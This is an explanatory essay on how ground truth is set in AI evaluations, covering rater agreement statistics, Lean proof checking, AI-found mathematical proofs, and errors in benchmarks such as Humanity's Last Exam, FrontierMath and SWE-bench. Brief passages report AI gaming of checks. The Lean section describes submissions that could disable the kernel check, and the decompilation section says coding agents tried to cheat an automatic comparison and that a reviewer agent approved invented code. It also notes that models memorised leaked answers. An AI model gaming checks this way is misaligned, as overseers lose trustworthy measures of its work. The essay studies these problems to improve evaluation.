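# Ground truth in the tasks AI systems are meant to automate

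## What ground truth is and how agreement is measured

In the evaluation of AI systems, ground truth is the answer to a task that evaluators treat as correct and use to score outputs. Sometimes there is little doubt about that answer. A computer program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, and if it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms. But two experienced researchers might give the same research proposal scores of 5 and 1 out of 5, and no program can determine which score is right. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, human researchers first judged the proposals independently, and their preferences matched only about as often as coin tosses would.

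An evaluator who wants a score still has to choose something to score against, called the evaluation target. This can be a proof check, a label, a vote, or a list of criteria. It may not match the correct answer, and some tasks may not have a correct answer.

### From the ground to the dataset

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. A satellite records the light that a patch of farmland reflects, but someone has to visit the patch to learn whether it holds maize or soya beans. Specialists have used the phrase for that kind of first-hand check since the 1960s, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, and it has since spread to computer science, psychology and economics. Hoffer still put it in quotation marks in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, a 1972 paper from Purdue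 University.

Observations made on the ground can be wrong. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, simulated surveys with errors in the ground data and found that these errors could substantially bias the estimated accuracy of a land-cover map and the estimated area of each type of land. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, wanted the discipline to stop using the phrase.

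Machine learning researchers kept the term "ground truth" but used it for the labels in a dataset. A dataset for training or testing a classifier pairs each item, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label, which is the answer that a person or group of people assigned to it. The label counts as ground truth even if nobody went anywhere to check it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which several raters label each item and the dataset's makers merge their answers into one, typically by majority vote for yes-or-no questions and by averaging for ratings on a scale. Under majority vote, a 3–2 split produces the same label as a 5–0 vote.

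Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, distinguishes the older sense of ground truth, the best available measure of something outside the data, from a purely operational one, whatever the labellers label. In some training sets, the labeller is another AI model, which often produces too many labels for anyone to verify in detail.

A label in this second sense can differ from the fact it stands for. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. The guide listed some species as of unknown edibility. The dataset's maker cautiously labelled these as poisonous and kept no record of which they were. That caution is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but it makes the labels a poor test of a classifier, which would be marked wrong for correctly classifying one of those species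 as edible.

The choice of categories also affects measured accuracy. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Mission planners choosing a landing site might need only the five classes, or they might need a distinction that the broader scheme removed.

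Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. This seems plainly correct about labels, since people chose the categories, the instruments and the experts. But a label can still be wrong. The mushroom either poisons people or it doesn't, so the cautious label might be an error.

### Existence, discovery and agreement

Writers on AI often treat three questions as one: whether a correct answer exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether people agree on it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why AI systems learn some tasks more easily than others, lists "objective truth" as the first property of a task that suits training, and defines it as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. This definition works for sudoku, because the answer exists and anyone can check it, so everyone agrees. In other tasks, the three questions can have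 different answers.

A question can have a correct answer that nobody can find. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. A crater that formed shortly before the first photograph of its area was therefore recorded as "not fresh", because the images couldn't show the day it formed.

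People can also disagree about a question even when it has a correct answer that can be found. If two people add the same pair of 900-digit numbers by hand and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, and a computer can immediately find the correct total.

People can agree and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. They gave the idea up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate how unreliable expert judgement can be. If someone had written a physics quiz in 1880 and settled the answers by polling professors, the professors might well have agreed unanimously, and wrongly, that light needs a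 medium.

Agreement doesn't show that a correct answer exists, either. Ten people may all prefer a blue shirt to a green one while ten others prefer the green, and on the ordinary view of taste neither group is wrong. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions are matters of taste, like the choice of shirt, or matters of fact, like whether the aether exists, and counting how many raters agree can't settle that dispute.

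### Why raters disagree

Two people may label the same item differently because one of them made a slip, the item is ambiguous, context is missing, they believe different things about the facts, or they hold different values.

Some disagreement comes from simple slips. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, note that one person may answer the same question differently at different times, partly through lapses of attention. Experts also make slips. Baig and colleagues recorded pairs of researchers discussing their differences over a proposal, and in a fair number of cases one of them had misread it.

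Even careful raters can disagree when an item is ambiguous. "Visiting relatives can be tiresome" has two grammatical readings, and nothing in the sentence favours either. A photograph may show both a dog and a bicycle when the form allows only one label, in which case more than one label is correct, as Basile and colleagues point out. The category itself can also be unclear. Fleisig and colleagues mention raters who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

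Missing context has a subtler effect, because raters fill the gap with guesses. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constituted it, presumably because a violation has consequences for somebody. Two raters who assume different purposes for a label can therefore disagree even when they see the same thing.

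Disagreements over fact and over value are easiest to tell apart in expert work. In the recorded discussions, some researchers disagreed because they had different expectations about whether a technique would carry over to new settings, or because one knew of earlier work that the other didn't. Others gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of completion, so two people could agree on every prediction about a project and still rank it differently.

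Basile and colleagues instead sort the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the rater, the item or the circumstances of the rating. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports a scheme that divides them into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity is a broad category, and separating beliefs from values within it is useful because new evidence can in principle settle a dispute about whether a technique works, but might not settle one about whether novelty matters more than feasibility.

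A second look catches slips that cause disagreement, and clearer instructions or a form that accepts several labels will resolve much ambiguity. Fleisig and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no ground truth, either because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who fully understand it hold different opinions. An evaluator can fix an underspecified task by adding the missing details. Where reasonable people differ, the evaluator has to choose whose opinion to use or, as some researchers of offensive language prefer, keep the disagreement in the data.

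It is hard to tell from the labels alone what caused a disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" came from translation, because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English counterparts. The resulting labels look just like careless mistakes. The same paper warns against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. A rater whose answers lie far from the group's average is statistically biased if the average is treated as the truth. That rater may be prejudiced, or may belong to the community in question and know more about the item than the rest of the group.

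### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much recent writing on automation classifies tasks as crisp or fuzzy, terms that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute take from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria and verifiable success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues present the two as ends of a spectrum.

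Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone could write a complete rule for which arrangements of pixels make up a bus. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, along with writing, which people can also judge reliably. They call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" only when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and they fear that these tasks could mislead automated safety research.

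The bus example doesn't quite fit the definition. If nearly everyone agrees about the photograph, the task is fuzzy only in the sense that nobody can state the criteria. The definition of a crisp task also requires both verifiable success and expert agreement, but a task can have one without the other, as the 900-digit sum showed. The terms are useful for a first sort, but "fuzzy" leaves open whether people disagree, whether they are wrong, and whether a correct answer exists.

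*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to a closely related split, between tasks that are easy and hard to verify, and likens it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources should be a separate category, and expected AI systems to take those over much sooner than the others. An example from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a diet of only bison and broccoli, fits this category. It takes a second to propose and years to test on a general population, but the test is an ordinary one.

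### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, people who independently judge the same items give the same answers. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Statisticians write it as p_o, for observed agreement. With more than two raters, one can average it over all pairs of raters.

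Its weakness is that raters can match by luck. Two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even with their eyes shut. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall share of yeses and noes but assigned them to the items at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares of each label and adding the products. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

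Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 items. If each says yes to 50 items, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each instead says yes to 90, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

| | Each rater says yes 50 times | Each rater says yes 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 items | 80 items |
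| Both say no | 40 items | 0 items |
| They differ | 20 items | 20 items |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The score is negative, even though the two raters agree on four items out of five, because they never agree on a no. Each rater said no to ten items, but never to the same one. If a no marks something rare and important, such as a faulty part on a production line, the raters have not jointly identified a single case. If the noes matter little, 80% may be the more useful number. Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is, so kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are not directly comparable.

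Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between raters on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels. If the 200 labels in the example are 100 yeses and 100 noes, two random labels differ with probability 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199), about 0.503, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.503, or 0.60. With 180 yeses and 20 noes, alpha is −0.11. Alpha and kappa are therefore nearly equal in this example, which has two raters and a yes-or-no question.

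Alpha is more useful for messier data because it works with any number of raters, even when some raters skipped some items. It can also count near misses as smaller disagreements. On a five-point scale, one common version squares the distance between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Percent agreement would count both pairs equally as mismatches.

None of these figures can show who is right. In the earlier example, two raters agree on 80 items of 100. If every item has one correct answer, yes or no, then exactly one rater is right on each of the 20 disputed items, and on the other 80 they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy is 90% if they are right on all 80 and 10% if they are wrong on all 80, but kappa is the same in both cases. Kappa also can't show who is right on the disputed items, where it might be the first rater every time,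 or the second. Basile and colleagues observe that dataset makers typically take high agreement as a sign of good data. High agreement is some evidence that the raters understood the task in the same way, but to learn whether they got the answers right, an evaluator needs something from outside the ratings, such as a biopsy or a proof check.

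## Mathematics and science questions: proof checkers and answer keys

In mathematics, an evaluator can check an answer without asking people to rate it. If two referees disagree about a proof, someone can translate it into the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. AI developers now often publish their mathematical results in Lean, the language of one such program. But most test questions in mathematics and science come with only an answer the question's author wrote, and no proof, so a score on them depends on whether that answer is right.

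### How Lean checks a proof

Someone first has to write the theorem as a formal statement, in which every symbol has an exact definition. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics.

The proof is then an object that Lean can inspect, called a proof term. Suppose h is a proof of "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even", and k is a proof of "12 is divisible by 4". In Lean, h is a function that takes a proof of the first half and returns a proof of the second, so h applied to k is a proof that 12 is even. To check this step, Lean only has to confirm that k proves exactly what h takes as input. If k proved that 12 is divisible by 3, Lean would reject the step, even though 12 is even.

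A serious theorem can need an enormous number of such steps, so hardly anyone writes them out by hand. Instead, a mathematician or an AI model writes short commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n", and Lean expands them into a proof term. Tactics are complicated programs and can have bugs, but a small separate program called the kernel checks the finished term against a short list of rules and rejects any bad step. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof.

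Evaluators take extra precautions when an AI system submits the proof, since the system might find a way to get accepted without proving anything. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A program called Comparator, which Lean's developers maintain, then compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects any submission that changes the statement, or that redefines one of its terms so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. It also rejects proofs that rest on axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which rules out "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Finally, it runs the proof through a clean copy of the kernel, because a submission can switch off the kernel's check on the machine where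 the model wrote it.

The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment Comparator runs in. There is also a small chance that a conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms, in which case no submission could pass.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel can't detect a formal statement that differs from what mathematicians meant. One conjecture in the test, by Erdős, is that every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains arbitrarily long runs of evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 1/2 and 1/3 both equal 0. If someone formalised the conjecture but left the reciprocals as natural numbers, no set would have an infinite sum. The formal statement would then be true because it applied to no sets, and the kernel would accept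 a very short proof of it.

The main safeguard is for a mathematician to read the formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their conjectures from an existing library and had software formalise the other 18. Bloom then compared each of those 18 with the original problem. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev had an AI tool complete the Lean proof for a different Erdős problem, #367, but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI.

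Careful reading doesn't help if the original wording has more than one meaning. In problem #741, Erdős considered a set A whose sums of two members have positive density, and asked whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. The exact density of a set is the share of the first N whole numbers that belong to it, as N grows. For some sets this share never settles, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities, roughly the highest and lowest levels the share keeps returning to. The answer to Erdős's question depends on which density is meant. An AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

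That agent came from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran it on 353 formalised statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems among those nine statements and consider only four of them unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the agent proved a variant, and the main problem remained open.

Problem #124 is a clearer case of a machine answering the literal question. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the version then on the website that collects Erdős's problems. That version allows the zeroth power of each base, which is always 1, and the extra 1s make the problem much easier. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had posed a harder version without them, and it isn't clear which one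 Erdős meant when he later repeated the question. One commenter suggested that people may have missed the easy solution because nobody had clearly separated the two versions until someone restated the problem for Lean.

### Two solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem

The same difficulty arose in 2026 over a problem with a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes under pressure, friction and any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (blowup). Fefferman (2022) set out four statements in the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, and asked for a proof of any one of them.

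| | Fluid filling all of space | Fluid repeating periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, a smooth solution exists for every smooth start | (A) | (B) |
| For some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth solution exists | (C) | (D) |

Statements (A) and (C) are not opposites, because both would be true if fluids broke down only when a suitable force acted on them. The opposite of (A) is that some fluid breaks down with no force acting on it.

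In September 2026 OpenAI proved (C) and (D). It published the proof with a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the fluid in this result starts at rest. Without a force it would stay at rest, so the blowup depends entirely on the force. In *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Howlett called forcing an "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem" (the Clay Mathematics Institute offers the prize). Two weeks later, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett called forcing a "controversial loophole".

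On November 20, the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a second solution. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, had proved blowup with no outside force, again with a Lean version. This result is stronger because it proves the breakdown statement, which allows any smooth force, including zero, and also disproves the existence statement for the same setting. The claim that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem was therefore already true in September by the official wording, but it became true for unforced fluids only in November.

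The prize rules partly anticipate this kind of dispute. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to answer the official description. For five of the seven prize problems, a counterexample that settles the problem as worded but leaves the real problem open after a reformulation can earn only a small award. This rule doesn't cover Navier–Stokes, for which a resolution in either direction goes through the standard procedure. OpenAI decided not to claim the prize, and The Next Web took this as the clearest signal of how the company rated its case. That inference seems weak, since Fefferman listed (C) explicitly and OpenAI may have had other reasons.

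The institute waits at least two years after publication, then asks whether the solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians. It judges this by evidence such as articles, conferences and awards, not by a proof checker. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". Even after a computer has checked a proof, the institute has to decide whether the proof answers the question it asked and who deserves the credit, neither of which the kernel can check.

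Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and they may not learn this from a checked proof. Tao ranked the November results by how well people had "digested" them. He put a blowup proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, first because it was written for human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper came next; it was technically readable but needed more work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement with many consequences for prime numbers, came last. Alpöge proved it with an internal AI model. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

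Some questions about a proof have no clear answer even when the proof is known to be correct. The model GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem #74 in six separate attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, but they called the distinction subtle and subjective.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so no two inputs give the same output.

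In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Written with x, y and z for the inputs, its three outputs are:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A patient student can check it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so F₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and similar sums give 0 for F₂ and F₃. Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false.

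Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. By contrast, Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, to the same day.

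Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's rule" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. If checking takes little effort, a developer can let a system make a huge number of attempts and keep the ones that pass.

But most open problems in mathematics require a proof about infinitely many cases rather than an object that anyone can test like this, and trying examples can't supply such a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point to two earlier tests, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, that had trouble even though they used only problems with checkable objects. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known value to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not a proof. The other test's makers estimated that 10–40% of its problems might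 have no solution of the required kind, and in July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.

A formal proof avoids much of this problem because it turns an argument about infinitely many cases into a finite text that the kernel can check. Writing that text can still take a lot of work. If an argument relies on a standard result missing from Mathlib, the model has to formalize that result in Lean first, so it may fail even when its approach is correct.

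The alternative is to ask experts, as the organisers of the First Proof project did. They used problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and 30 referees marked 39 proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, two or three to each proof. The referees could consider novelty and clarity as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Adamczewski and Bloom regard these verdicts as more nuanced but subjective, and the referees would have to repeat the work for every new system.

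### When the answer key is wrong

Many tests of mathematics and science avoid proofs by asking for a short answer and comparing it with an answer key. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with recorded answers, the model submits a small program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Scoring is automatic and depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as a derivation. If the key is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit.

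Researchers who audited such keys found many mistakes. One early audit covered MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers used for years to compare language models. Gema and colleagues published this audit in 2024 as MMLU-Redux, for which experts re-examined 5,700 questions. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. Among the virology questions they examined, 57% did. Some of the faulty questions had the wrong answer in the key, while others had several correct options or none.

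Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to replace tests like MMLU, has had similar problems. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited its chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI literature searches. It found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it would be a solid in bulk.

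The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted only questions that leading models had failed. This probably added to the errors, because a model can fail a question not only when the question is hard but also when the model is right and the answer key is wrong.

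Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and that models can answer 80% of the questions correctly. The models fail 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key. They are also marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The exam keeps the questions marked wrong, about 240 in total, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam. The effect is much smaller if the models can answer few of the submitted questions, because most of the questions with a correct key are then kept too.

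Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, later reviewed a similar subset themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% when they relied on a single expert's judgement. Their figures and FutureHouse's measure slightly different things, because FutureHouse looked for conflict with published research, which can itself be mistaken, while Phan and colleagues looked for conflict between experts. It still seems likely that a substantial share of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong, since even the lower figure is almost one in five. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

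*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revision of FrontierMath, a pure mathematics benchmark, which the research group Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Some of these 147 problems may have had a flawed question but a defensible answer in the key, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The ranking would change little if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion.

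Typical FrontierMath problems take a researcher hours, and the hardest take days, so a second person can't check an answer quickly. Each of these problems presumably has a correct answer that mathematicians would accept once they saw the argument. The errors lasted because checking took so much work, even though mathematics is as exact as any subject.

Errors in an answer key distort scores most when models are nearly perfect. If the key to a 100-question test has 5 wrong answers, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%. A model that has memorised the key, perhaps because it leaked into the training data, scores 100%, even though 5 of its answers are wrong. A model that answers half the questions correctly, including about half of those with wrong keys, scores about 47.5%, so the errors lower its score by only half as many points as the perfect model's.

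On this test, a model can score above 95% only by giving some wrong answers, so an evaluator who ranks two models at 96% and 98% may be measuring which one has memorised more of the key. The wrong entries can also help expose memorisation. If the key gives 5,184 where the correct answer is 5,148, a model that answers 5,184 has either made the same mistake as the question's author or seen the key.

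## Software: passing the tests and being good enough to use

For some programming tasks, a program can check the result almost as strictly as Lean checks a proof. One is rebuilding the source code of an old video game. Programmers write a game in a language such as C, and a compiler translates their code into the bytes that a console or PC runs. Players normally get only the bytes. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new C code that the original compiler, with the original settings, turns into exactly the same bytes.

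This comparison gives a pass or a fail without human judgement, so an AI agent can repeat it unattended for hours. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* names it as one of three reasons so many of these projects reached milestones in autumn 2026, along with better tools and volunteers' years of earlier work. A moderately sized game used to take volunteers years to decompile, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists followed each other's progress. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that the administrator closed the site in October because AI had broken the community side of the work.

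Agents can do much worse without the check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months spent rebuilding a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. In the first month, three AI agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, and their version started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented logic in some places, removed it in others, and replaced simple memory lookups with ones that were orders of magnitude slower.

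The reviewing agent approved this because nobody had defined "correct". Heumann also wanted the game modernised, so a departure from the original could count as an improvement, and the reviewer accepted whatever justification the other agents had written in their comments. The team later postponed the modernisation and added an automatic comparison with the original, which the agents at first tried to cheat. Tom's Hardware reported that by October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte.

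Functions that don't match can still be correct, since different bytes can do the same thing. Matching code also varies in quality. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, wants the code to look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written, so that later functions can build on it. A perfect match also reproduces the original's bugs, some of which Heumann had hoped to fix. The comparison can therefore show that the new program behaves like the old one, but not that anyone would want to maintain it.

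### How SWE-bench scores a fix

Someone fixing a bug has no finished program to match. The usual substitute is a set of tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of something wrong or missing. Developers have already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The AI model gets the text of the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests.

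OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that scoring uses two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set, called regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so it catches fixes that break something else. A model solves the problem only if every test in both sets passes.

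One of the issues concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The function finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, it left out x = 0, which is an answer because 289 is 17 × 17. A test for the fix could check that the function's answers include 0. A regression test could check that the function still finds the answers it found before in other cases.

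### Tests that reject valid fixes

The actual tests for the SymPy problem check more than that. The original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI calls such tests too wide. It calls tests too narrow if they accept only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests crash before they can check its fix.

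OpenAI had already tried to weed out such problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of AI coding. Its 2026 audit covered the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other faults.

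The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The figure represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve any of those honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so there may have been little left to gain.

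Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which it had presumably learned from its training data. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain problems, each of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's text. Flawed tests favour a model that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the flawed tests and the leaked solutions.

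OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public problems, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken problems. Human engineers, five to each problem, found 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the problems by then, so even if they solved every sound problem, about ten points of their score came from broken ones.

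In the second audit, OpenAI renamed one of its categories from overly wide tests to underspecified prompts. Both names fit because the tests check for something the description doesn't mention, and a benchmark's makers could fix this by removing the extra tests or adding the missing requirement. The mismatch arises because open-source developers often discuss a change at length before merging it, and they write tests to check that one change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

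### Tests that accept bad fixes

An audit of problems that models fail is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong solutions pass. Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check only that 2023 isn't one and 2024 is. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes both tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900. In 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro problems, the fault the human engineers named most often was tests that check too little. The figure from the AI agents' review was 4.1%.

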